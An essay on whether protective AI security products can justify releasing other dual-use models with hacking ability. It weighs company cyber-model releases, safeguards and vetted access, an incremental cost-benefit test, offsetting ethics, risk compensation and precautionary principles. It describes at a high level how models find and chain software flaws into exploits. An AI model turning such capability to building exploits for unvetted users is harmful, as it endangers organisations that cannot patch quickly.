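# Can a product that improves safety justify releasing other dual-use AI capabilities?

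## What does it mean for one product to justify another?

AI companies sell some products whose stated purpose is to reduce a risk, such as models that find security flaws in software so that people can fix them. The same companies build models that could help criminals break into computers, and they often cite their protective work to justify releasing those models. The strength of that justification depends on how the two products are connected.

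Two OpenAI announcements from August 2026 can serve as the example. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official spoke of plans to delay the release. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved security professionals that the company had trained to refuse fewer risky requests.

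OpenAI did not say in either announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber was a reason to release Astra. If it had, the question would be whether helping security teams find and repair flaws with GPT-5.6-Cyber counts in favour of letting the public use Astra. That question soon became practical. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would release Astra soon, with the most advanced hacking functions open at first only to a small group of testers. In November, it introduced a successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. GPT-5.6-Cyber is also not purely defensive, because OpenAI trained it to build attacks as well as to find flaws.

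### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to make software do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working method for doing so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains the difference in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) using a common programming error, the buffer overflow, in which incoming data runs past the end of the memory set aside for it. A successful attack requires both finding the careless line of code, which is discovery, and working out exactly which input will corrupt the memory so that the program runs the attacker's own instructions, which is exploit development.

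A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, so they have no patch (an update that removes the flaw). Once the flaw is public and a patch exists, it becomes an N-day, which remains dangerous on every machine without the update. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, consider N-days more dangerous in some ways, because an attacker can use the patch to find the flaw. Anthropic explains that researchers customarily publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. That margin is under pressure because Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, can turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours rather than weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's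 Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

A dual-use capability serves both protective and harmful ends, as most security skills do. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives the example of Wireshark and Metasploit, two standard tools that defenders and attackers both use every day. Dual use comes in degrees, which *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) illustrates with a request that expands in three steps. A user first asks a model to scan some private code for common vulnerabilities, which would give an attacker only a little help. The user then asks it to write an exploit for anything it finds, which is the main technical work of an attack. Finally, the user asks it to search the internet for targets and run the exploit against them, which leaves almost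 nothing for a human to do.

Even the mildest version of that request might come from a burglar. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the harm from many requests depends on who is asking and why, which a model cannot learn from the text because anyone can type a false reason. Wybitul proposes checking people's identity and credentials before giving them sensitive answers.

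### Safeguards and kinds of release

Safeguards are technical measures that stop a model from giving harmful information or taking harmful actions. A developer can train the model to refuse requests, or add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and block dangerous ones. Anthropic sorts security requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four classes. It prohibits work such as building ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", including exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), although security professionals do both as part of their jobs. It allows much "low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and intends to allow all plainly benign work, such as debugging or installing patches. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some harmless requests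 as well.

A general release makes a model available to any customer, usually behind safeguards like these. A restricted release makes it available only to vetted users, often with fewer safeguards. The same model can be released both ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying system, sold to everyone as Fable with strong safeguards and to approved organisations as Mythos. Vetting varies with the task. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allows individual researchers to get access for defensive tasks such as analysing malware, with a decision usually due in two days. Only organisations can get permission to develop exploits. Anthropic and the US government together review each applicant who wants to test systems like power grids.

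In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can run the model on their own machines. The developer can then no longer vet users, monitor what they do or withdraw the model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, raised this concern when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, he guessed that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, after which ransomware gangs could use them without leaving traces for the police.

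### Why finding and exploiting overlap

Patching and exploiting software both start with reading unfamiliar code and working out how it will behave on input its author never expected, which is close to what any good programmer does. Carlini and colleagues report that general progress in coding, reasoning and working unaided made Mythos Preview better at both, although Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack.

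Defenders also need exploits, because a team with a thousand bug reports has to decide which to fix first, and a working exploit shows that a bug is serious. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Someone reading the code might have dismissed it, assuming that a standard protection would stop any attack. That piece of code lacked the protection, and the researchers saw this only because the model built a working exploit.

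Exploiting a vulnerability is harder than finding one. A modern system has several layers of defence, so one flaw is rarely enough. An attacker who can overwrite part of the Linux kernel's memory, for instance, still needs another flaw to find out what is stored there, because the system shuffles the memory layout. Models have differed most in their ability to chain flaws together like this. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 model was good at finding vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in the standard set-up,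 which it did in 21 cases.

The gap has persisted in later models. Anthropic held back cyber training from Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and the model still found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of tests, against 80% for the more restricted Mythos 5. But it produced full exploits for only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5, Quartz (2026) reported. Some of this may reflect how people measure the two skills. Epoch AI points out that no test of flaw-finding was hard enough to separate the best models, and that older models were already good at it. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw.

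A developer can use the gap between finding bugs and exploiting them when it decides what to release. Anthropic blocks exploit generation and penetration testing in Opus 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. Stanislav Fort, who runs the security firm Aisle, says in Axios' *Scoop* that restricting a model makes "more sense" when the worry is exploits rather than bug-finding.

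### Five arguments

People who defend a risky release by pointing to safety benefits may be making any of five arguments. These arguments sound alike, and one announcement can contain several of them, but each needs different evidence.

The net-benefit argument is that a product, considered on its own, does more good than harm. OpenAI made this argument for GPT-5.6-Cyber, acknowledging that a model with reduced safeguards carries extra risk but saying that getting such models to defenders was crucial. To support the argument, a company would have to estimate the attacks that the product prevents and the attacks that it makes possible, both compared with a world in which people had only the other available tools. Usage statistics would not be enough because, as Linder and colleagues observe, the benefits of a security tool build up across many ordinary users, while most of the harm may come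 from a few skilled attackers. A product with 99% honest customers could therefore still do more harm than good.

The dependence argument is that the safe product cannot exist without the risky one. For example, someone might claim that nobcan build a model that patches software well without also making it able to attack software. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme that gave companies early access to Mythos Preview, comes close to this when it traces the model's security skills directly to its broader ability with code. The evidence would have to come from attempts to get one skill without the other, either in training or by adding safeguards afterwards. If training cannot separate the skills but safeguards can, a company has to build the dangerous capability to get the protective one, but does not have to release it. The dependence could also be financial, if sales of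 a general model pay for free security work, and the evidence would then be in the company's accounts.

According to the head-start argument, releasing the safe product first lowers the risk of the later one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the makers of critical software so that they could begin securing that software before similar models became widely available. The argument needs evidence that the first release reduced the risk of the second. A count of flaws found is not enough, because finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainer has written a patch and users have installed it. When Anthropic announced the programme, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The argument also depends on whether the repaired flaws are the ones that the later model would have found, and on how long the head start lasts before a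 rival or an open-weight model ends it. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to be widely available within six to twelve months.

Offsetting means that the good of one product makes up for the harm of another, whether or not the first reduces that harm. No company in the examples above has argued this openly, but a hypothetical developer might say that its free code scanner has prevented so many attacks on hospitals that releasing its new biology model is justified despite some added risk. The developer would need a common measure for the two effects, and proof that the scanner's benefits would not have come anyway. It would also have to say who gained and who now bears the risk, because they may be different people. And if the scanner would keep protecting hospitals without the biology model being released, the developer would have to explain why the scanner's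 benefits should count in the decision to release the model.

The trust argument treats the safe product as a sign of its maker's competence or good faith. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and someone could cite this as a reason to trust the company with a more dangerous model. The evidence would be the company's record when things went wrong: how often people got past the safeguards, how fast it closed the holes, whether it reported embarrassing incidents, and whether outsiders could check. That record would also have to be relevant to the new release. A company that has served only a few hundred vetted security teams may have learned little about what happens when anyone can sign up.

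The last of these is easy to confuse with the head-start argument. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, by the programmer Willison, quotes Anthropic's plan to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before offering models like Mythos widely. If the trial produces better safeguards, it makes the later release safer, and tests could show by how much. But if Anthropic's willingness to run the trial is meant to reassure people, the argument relies on trust in Anthropic, and testing the safeguards can't show whether that trust is warranted.

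OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating system kernel, each of which could let an intruder gain greater control of a machine. For the net-benefit argument for releasing Astra, this is good initial evidence of the benefits, but not of the size of the harms. It supports a head-start argument only to the extent that people install the fixes before attackers get something as capable. It has little bearing on whether OpenAI can keep attackers from using Astra's own hacking skills.

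## Can the good done by one product be set against the risk of another?

Suppose everyone installs fixes for the 400 kernel vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6-Cyber found, and the fixes prevent many attacks. OpenAI could then fairly say that its products, taken together, had made computers safer. But that would not show that releasing Astra to the public was right, because the fixes would protect people whether or not Astra was released. The fixes would matter to that decision only if they made Astra less dangerous, or if OpenAI could not have produced them without releasing Astra.

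### The incremental test

The incremental test puts this comparison into numbers. Let V be expected benefit minus expected harm, measured against a world with neither product. If A is the protective product and B is the risky one, a company can justify B only if:

V(A and B) > V(A)

Suppose one product is a scanner that finds flaws in software so that its owners can fix them, and another is a coding assistant that saves programmers time but can also write exploits. The scanner prevents 100 units of loss, where a unit might be a million dollars of damage. The assistant brings 20 units of benefit and 60 units of harm. Releasing the assistant therefore does a net 40 units of harm, even though the two products together still do a net 60 units of good.

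A company that looked only at its total could keep making the same mistake. It could release a second assistant, just as harmful as the first, and still be at +20. Only a third would push the total below zero, although all three did the same damage.

The scanner's value appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If the company found that the scanner prevented 200 units of loss instead of 100, releasing the assistant would still make things worse by 40. So as long as the products don't affect each other, better evidence about the scanner is irrelevant to whether the company should release the assistant.

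Suppose the scanner has already led people to fix most of the flaws that the assistant's users would attack, so that the assistant does 10 units of harm instead of 60. Because the assistant's benefit is 20, it now adds 10, and the two products together are worth +110. This is the head-start argument, and in this example it holds only if the scanner removes more than two-thirds of the assistant's harm, bringing it below 20. If the scanner removed only half, the assistant would do 30 units of harm and make things worse by 10.

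This reduction is easy to count twice. If the assistant were already available, adding the scanner would be worth 150 units, 100 from its ordinary work and 50 from making the assistant less harmful. A company might credit the scanner with all 150 and later credit the assistant with another 10, for a total of 160, but the products together are worth only 110.

Passing the test also doesn't make a general release the best choice. Suppose selling the assistant only to vetted users would keep 15 of its 20 units of benefit and cut its harm from 10 to 2. The restricted release would then have a net benefit of 13, compared with 10 for the general release.

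### When one product depends on the other

If the company cannot offer the scanner without releasing the assistant, the choice is between releasing both (+60) and releasing neither (0). Releasing both is then better, unless people can get similar protection another way. If a rival sells a weaker scanner that prevents 70 units of loss, people are better off with that scanner and no assistant.

| Facts about the products | Value without B | Value with A and B | What B adds |
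|---|---|---|---|
| A and B do not affect each other | +100 | +60 | −40 |
| A cuts B's harm from 60 to 10 | +100 | +110 | +10 |
| A cannot exist without B | 0 | +60 | +60 |
| A cannot exist without B, but a substitute for A is worth 70 | +70 | +60 | −10 |

A developer can partly separate a model's ability to find flaws in code from its ability to exploit them. Opus 5 finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but is much worse at exploiting them. This weakens a common argument that protection depends on a risky release, which is that a model that understands code well enough to find flaws will also be able to exploit them. The argument has some merit, as Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, which it was not taught, suggests.

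Even if the skills were inseparable, the company could run the model itself and send the results to the software's maintainers, or give the model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. To justify a general release on these grounds, the company would have to show that the protective work would suffer without public access to the model.

Security teams use exploits to decide which bugs to fix first, so a defender might answer that exploits are part of the protective work. That is a good reason to give exploit-writing tools to security teams, but not to everyone else. The harm caused by giving security teams these tools should then be counted against the scanner's benefits, which may well outweigh it.

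The other common reason is that the assistant's sales may fund the free scanner. Testing this requires knowing what the scanner's budget would be without the assistant. Suppose that the assistant's profits pay for 30% of the scanner's work, and that the scanner's benefits would shrink in proportion. Without the assistant, the scanner would still prevent 70 units of loss, which is better than the +60 from having both. In this example, the funding argument succeeds only if the assistant's profits pay for more than 40% of the scanner's work and no other source would replace the money. The company might be able to charge large customers for the scanner, find a government or a charity to pay for it, or sell something less dangerous.

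Useful evidence would include how the company paid for the scanner before it began selling the assistant, and whether it has bound itself to spend the assistant's profits on security. Without such a commitment, the profits might pay for the next risky model.

When the good can't be done without the harm, philosophers tend not to see it as offsetting. Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting* (2019), describes someone who may step on a bystander's foot because it is the only way to reach five people in danger. Foerster contrasts this with Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities to make up for it. Jeff's arrangement looks questionable largely because he could give the money without eating meat. John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, discuss a traveller who can afford to have trees planted only with money earned on a business trip by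 air. They doubt that this is offsetting, and suggest that the traveller is choosing the lesser evil.

### Uncertainty and harm that cannot be undone

All these figures are averages over outcomes nobody can predict. A harm of 60 might mean a near-certain loss of 60 or a 6% chance of losing 1,000. In *Utilitarianism and Climate Change* (2023), Broome argues that people who don't know what an action will do should look at its average effect, weighting each outcome by its probability. Broome acknowledges that others disagree, because giving extra weight to avoiding very bad outcomes seems plausible.

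A small chance of a huge loss can reverse the answer even without any extra weight. In the favourable case, the assistant adds 10 units. Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that someone uses it to cause a disaster that does 50,000 units of harm, such as a long failure of a national power grid. The expected harm is 50 units, so the assistant now makes things worse by 40. It would break even if the chance were one in 5,000. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to tell one in 1,000 from one in 5,000.

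Broome describes the same difficulty in estimates of the damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. A proper estimate would include the small chance that climate change destroys civilisation, but economists have no adequate way to put a value on that, so they leave it out, which has the same effect on the total as assuming the chance is zero. Withholding a product can also carry a small chance of disaster, if attackers may get a similar tool elsewhere before defenders have fixed the grid's software, so the sum should include that chance as well as the chance of disaster from release.

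Harm that cannot be undone also gives a company a reason to wait. Suppose the assistant's 10 units of harm are an average: there is a 90% chance that it does no harm and a 10% chance that it does 100 units. Releasing it now gives an average net gain of 10 units, which is better than never releasing it. But if the company could first run tests that would reveal whether the assistant is harmful, and the delay lost 2 units of benefit, it would release the assistant only if it were harmless, and the average net gain would rise to about 16.

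The answer changes if the company can withdraw the assistant after release. If it could withdraw the dangerous version after 5 units of harm, before the product had done much good, releasing now would be worth 17.5 on average, slightly more than waiting. This may be possible for a company that sells access through its own servers, but not for one that publishes a model's weights. This reasoning uses ordinary averages and does not rely on the precautionary principle, the family of rules that call for protection before harm is certain.

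### Risk compensation

People may take more risks when they feel protected, which economists call risk compensation or offsetting behaviour. If they do, a safety product will improve safety less than its engineers expect.

The best-known study is Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, and other safety features in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no overall reduction in deaths. It appeared that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman attributed this to drivers taking less care because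 they felt safer.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering explain the reasoning behind this in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006). Drivers want to be safe, but they also want to arrive quickly. An airbag makes driving at any given speed less dangerous, so drivers have less reason to go slowly. A driver can keep the same speed and get all the extra safety, go faster until the risk of injury is back where it started, or speed up so much as to end up less safe than before. We cannot tell from theory alone which of these will happen.

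Most later studies of the same rules found less compensation than Peltzman had. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the devices appeared much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of compensation.

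Winston and his co-authors revived the idea by studying individual drivers instead of national totals. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. Careful drivers were more likely to buy the safer cars, which could make the devices look more effective than they were. After allowing for this, the researchers found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on accidents or injuries. But only 32 of the 646 accidents in their sample involved even a possible injury. Airbags matter mostly in serious crashes, so a sample with so few injuries could easily miss a real benefit.

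Racing drivers may compensate for safer cars more fully than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, concluded that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of casualties about the same. Peltzman has since called his own 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept the basic theory and the debate is over how large the response is in each case.

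Car studies can't show how large the effect would be for software, but they suggest what to look for. Programmers who rely on the scanner might review their own code less carefully, and managers might put off installing updates. In the favourable example, the assistant added 10 units because the scanner cut the assistant's harm from 60 to 10. If carelessness meant the harm fell only to 25, the assistant would make things worse by 5 units. The harm may also fall on people other than those who become careless, just as pedestrians got no protection from the padding inside the cars.

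The company can also behave like Peltzman's drivers, trading extra safety for speed, if it responds to a safer environment by releasing something riskier. This differs from moral licensing, the psychological idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. A purely calculating company would have the same incentive, because the incentive doesn't depend on feeling virtuous.

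### The ethics of offsetting

So far the test has compared better and worse worlds. Scott Alexander's essay *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) calls this axiology, the study of what is good, and distinguishes it from morality. The distinction matters here because a release could make the world better overall while harming people who have a right not to be harmed.

Philosophers have studied this problem mainly through carbon offsets, as when someone who takes a flight pays for tree planting that removes the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air. In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome distinguished between a general duty to do good and a duty of justice, which we owe to particular people and which normally forbids harming them even for a greater good. He argued that people who offset all their emissions do no harm by emitting, and so do no injustice. Dan Baras's *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) rejects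 the stronger claim that offsetting is morally the same as never having emitted. If it were, an average American could go on emitting over 14 tonnes a year without guilt by paying about $210.

Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when two actions can be acceptable together although one would be too risky by itself. In one example, Meg goes out in a motor boat that leaks a toxin into a river from which a town downstream drinks. She also runs a machine that removes toxin from the water, so the expected level of poison is the same as if she had stayed at home. Barry and Cullity conclude that she imposes no extra risk on anyone in the town.

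Meg would still fail the incremental test if the pleasure of boating were worth less than the harm done by the toxin. The town would be best off if she ran the extractor and stayed ashore. Barry and Cullity reach a different answer because they compare what she does with a world in which she neither boats nor extracts. A developer could similarly say that it built the scanner only to make up for the assistant, and that the two together leave everyone as safe as before. This may be a fair answer to the charge of recklessness. But Barry and Cullity say in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset* that offsetting may still face other objections, including that the person could be doing more good.

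The defence also doesn't cover benefits the developer already owed. In another of their cases, a town has already paid someone to remove 100 units of toxin. He removes them, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. He gets no credit for the extraction, because he owed it to the town. Likewise, a developer cannot use a scanner to offset a new risk if customers have already paid for the scanner, or if the developer promised it as a condition of an earlier release. And if the scanner has been running for a year and will keep running, the only remaining decision is whether to add the assistant, so the incremental test applies again.

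Barry and Cullity also argue that preventing someone else from doing harm does not offset harm of one's own. Suppose a man pays his neighbour to cancel a boat trip, then takes an equally polluting trip himself. The river is no more polluted than it would have been, but he seems to have acted wrongly. An AI company would be doing the same if it persuaded a rival not to release a hacking model and then released one just as dangerous. The marginal risk argument, that a release adds little because other systems already pose the same danger, has a similar weakness.

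Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* (2024), thinks this rule is too strict. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and the man and Ned each plan a trip that would add 100. The man could spend $100 to extract 100 units, which would leave 1,100 in the river after both trips. Or he could pay Ned $50 to stay at home and spend the other $50 to extract 50 units, which would leave 1,050. Barry and Cullity's rule allows the first plan and forbids the second, although the second is better for the town. Berkey proposes that people should spend at least what it would cost to remove all their own pollution, using whatever mix of methods reduces the risk most. Under this rule, a developer could get credit for preventing other people's attacks, but it could not spend less on safety just because its competitors were careless.

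### When the people protected are not the people endangered

Greg boats on the same river as Meg but runs his extractor on a different one. The total amount of toxin is the same as in Meg's case, but people on the first river are in more danger than before. Barry and Cullity see no clear way to justify that by pointing to the lower risk to people on the second river.

Software companies will often be closer to Greg than to Meg. A scanner mostly helps organisations that have staff to read its reports and install the fixes. Attackers who use the assistant may do best against organisations without such staff, like a small clinic with old computers. If so, the company can foresee that the assistant will endanger different organisations from the ones the scanner protects.

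Stefánsson argues in *Should I offset or should I do more good* that even carbon offsetting has this problem. The weather is so sensitive to small changes that a Sunday drive could cause a storm in one place, while the trees planted to offset it prevent a flood somewhere else. The people harmed and the people helped would almost certainly be different. Barry and Cullity reply by imagining a lottery in which someone draws a ball from a bag to decide who will suffer. Shaking the bag beforehand will probably change who loses, but it makes nobody more likely to lose. They say the same is true of emitting and offsetting, provided people buy enough offsets at the right times.

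John and colleagues challenge this reply with the case of a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd, then throws the crowd her bulletproof vest without knowing who will pick it up. Even if the vest lowers each person's risk by exactly as much as the bullets raised it, she still seems to have done something terrible. Keeping everyone's overall risk the same may therefore not be enough when someone deliberately adds a danger. A defender of offsetting could reply that intent matters, since the mercenary is trying to kill people and a driver is not. An AI developer is more like the driver. But this disagreement arises only when nobody can predict who will suffer. If the clinics are predictably worse off, Barry and Cullity would object too.

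Some philosophers object less to moving harm from one person to another. Elson argues in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* that doing so need not be unjust and that we can't avoid it. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, also by Berkey, suggests that people who are unjustly better off have a weaker claim to compensation when the money could do much more good elsewhere. That might help justify releasing a product that endangers rich banks and protects poor clinics, but not one that does the reverse.

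Consent could make Greg's conduct acceptable. If everyone on the first river had agreed to the extra toxin, perhaps in return for payment, they would have much less to complain about. A bank that buys the scanner can agree to its risks in a contract, but a company has no practical way to ask every patient whose records might be stolen using the assistant. The company could argue that people would have agreed if asked. This is plausible for those downstream from Meg, whose risk hasn't risen, but much less so for people who would face more danger and get nothing in return.

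When harm falls on the wrong person, the usual remedy is to compensate them. John and colleagues compare a man who drops a brick above a woman's foot and catches it in time with one who lets it hit her and then pays her hospital bill. The second man owes her that payment, but he has still harmed her. If the brick had killed her, he could not have compensated her. And once thieves have published someone's medical records, no one can make them secret again. Protection against harms like these has to be in place before the danger arises.

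Barry and Cullity consider this kind of delay for carbon offsets. Broome estimated that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Barry and Cullity calculate that if offsets take effect a year late on average, the remaining harm is only about four hours of lost life, because carbon dioxide does its damage over more than a thousand years. Attacks on software happen much faster. When attackers need hours to turn a new flaw into an exploit and users need weeks to install the patch, most of the damage may come during the delay.

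### The consequentialist reply

Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would say that these objections give too much weight to *which* people suffer. Suppose that a release would prevent attackers from shutting down a thousand hospitals but would help them to shut down a hundred others. The patients in the hundred hospitals did not consent to the release, but the patients in the thousand would not have consented to a ban either. There are ten times as many patients in the second group, and their deaths would matter just as much. On this view, anyone who refuses to release the product is responsible for choosing to let the larger group suffer. Refusing seems safer only because the people in that group will never be identified.

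A rule against endangering anyone without their consent would also forbid much of ordinary life. Barry and Cullity calculate that fifty years of driving by one American takes about 80 hours of life from young pedestrians on average, yet we let people drive for convenience or fun. Patients who didn't know which hospital they would end up in would all have reason to choose the release, because it would make each of them safer. Broome writes that utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total well-being, have no objection to harming people "so long as there is a greater benefit to be gained".

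This is a strong argument for releasing a product that passes the incremental test. If the assistant adds a net 10 units after every harm is counted, someone who wants to block it has to explain why the harm to the people it endangers should outweigh the larger benefit to others. One can answer that people have rights a company may not trade away, but many people would find that hard to maintain if the benefit were large enough.

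Consequentialism is a poor argument for offsetting, though, because it favors doing the good without the harm. John and colleagues imagine Marvin, who enjoys arson. He burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in poor countries and prevents at least as many deaths. A consequentialist who wants the best available result would tell Marvin to donate without burning the house. Likewise, if the scanner alone is worth +100 and the scanner and assistant together are worth +60, a consequentialist would tell the company to keep the scanner and drop the assistant. Broome notes that utilitarians would not even recommend carbon offsets, since $10 spent on them saves about four hours of life, while $10 given to a good malaria charity saves more than 500.

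People who reject consequentialism but want to allow some offsetting face a different problem. John and colleagues argue that if helping strangers can make up for a minor wrong, then a little more help should make up for a slightly worse one, and so on until a large enough donation excuses Marvin. The only way to stop this progression is to draw a sharp line, with no explanation for where it falls.

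Some versions of consequentialism allow offsetting. One that Foerster describes asks only that people do enough good over their whole lives, so a large good deed could make up for a harmful one, though by that standard Marvin's donation might excuse the arson. Another version, actualism, holds that people should take into account what they will in fact do later, even if they could do better. Foerster applies this to Jeff, who would not make his extra donation if he gave up meat, so an actualist can say that he may eat it. By the same reasoning, a company that would cancel the scanner if it could not sell the assistant may sell the assistant. Many philosophers count this as a reason to reject actualism, because it lets people excuse a harmful act by pointing to their own unwillingness to behave better. John and colleagues add that this defence works only if people are nearly certain that they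 won't do the good deed otherwise and cannot do it now. A company's directors usually can do it now, by voting to keep the scanner.

A government regulator is in a different position because it does not control the directors' decision. If they really will cancel the scanner, the regulator faces a choice between +60 and 0, whatever it thinks of their motives. It may have other options, such as buying the scanner, paying another firm to build one, or requiring the company to keep it running. Any of these that preserved more than 60 units of benefit after costs would be better than accepting the assistant. Foerster points out that a rule allowing offsetting might do more good than a stricter rule, if people would follow the lenient rule and ignore the strict one. But if regulators accept such bargains, other companies will have a reason to tie their most useful safety products to their riskiest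 releases, including safety products they would otherwise have offered separately.

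## What does precautionary reasoning ask of each product?

The incremental test needs estimates of benefit and harm, but for a new AI model, people can often describe a disaster without being able to say how likely it is. Governments have faced the same problem with chemicals, genetically modified crops and the climate, and many have responded by adopting some version of the precautionary principle. German environmental policy included a version in the mid-1970s, and by the time of Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), at least fourteen international documents did.

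### Versions of the principle

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't require anyone to act. People who want a restriction don't have to prove that the harm will happen, but they still have to show that the threat is serious and that the measure is cost-effective.

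In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Racine, Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding standard. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible ones. Whoever proposes an activity "should bear the burden of proof". The decision must be open and democratic, include the people the activity might harm, and consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

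Moving the burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose nobody has tested whether a model can break into a power grid's control systems. If critics bear the burden, the company can sell the model because there is no evidence of harm, and it has a reason not to look for any. If the company bears the burden, the model stays off the market until someone runs the tests. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) counts this as a strength of the principle, because firms then know they must research their own risks.

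According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the company would have to show that its model is safe up to some agreed threshold, and it is a common misreading to think the company must prove perfect safety, which nobody could do. The two sides could also share the burden. Critics would have to offer some evidence of serious harm, and the company would then have to supply information about its product.

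Philosophers and lawyers usually call versions like Rio's weak, and versions that require precautions or reverse the burden of proof strong. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, divides them more finely into four:

| Version | What it asks | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Don't rule out regulation because the harm is uncertain | Critics must show a risk of substantial harm, but not certain harm |
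| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Regulators must estimate where harm begins, but need not show harm within the margin |
| Best available technology | Use the best protective technology if substantial harm is possible | The company must use it unless it can show there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibition | Ban the activity if substantial harm is possible | The company must show there is no appreciable risk before it can proceed |

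For an AI company, "best available technology" might mean selling a model only with the strongest safeguards anyone has built, while "prohibition" would mean not selling it. Another version of the precautionary principle permits governments to restrict an activity but doesn't oblige them to. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on regulating AI under international law, notes that this version can help shield a state from claims under economic law when it restricts a product on uncertain evidence.

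### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. People buy smoke alarms without waiting for proof of a fire, and he thinks governments should sometimes act on incomplete evidence too. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify a restriction.

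Sunstein criticizes a precautionary principle that would require governments to regulate any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that nobody could follow it, because every option, including doing nothing, carries a possible risk. He writes that the principle "leads in no direction at all". The more usual objection is that such a rule would cost too much.

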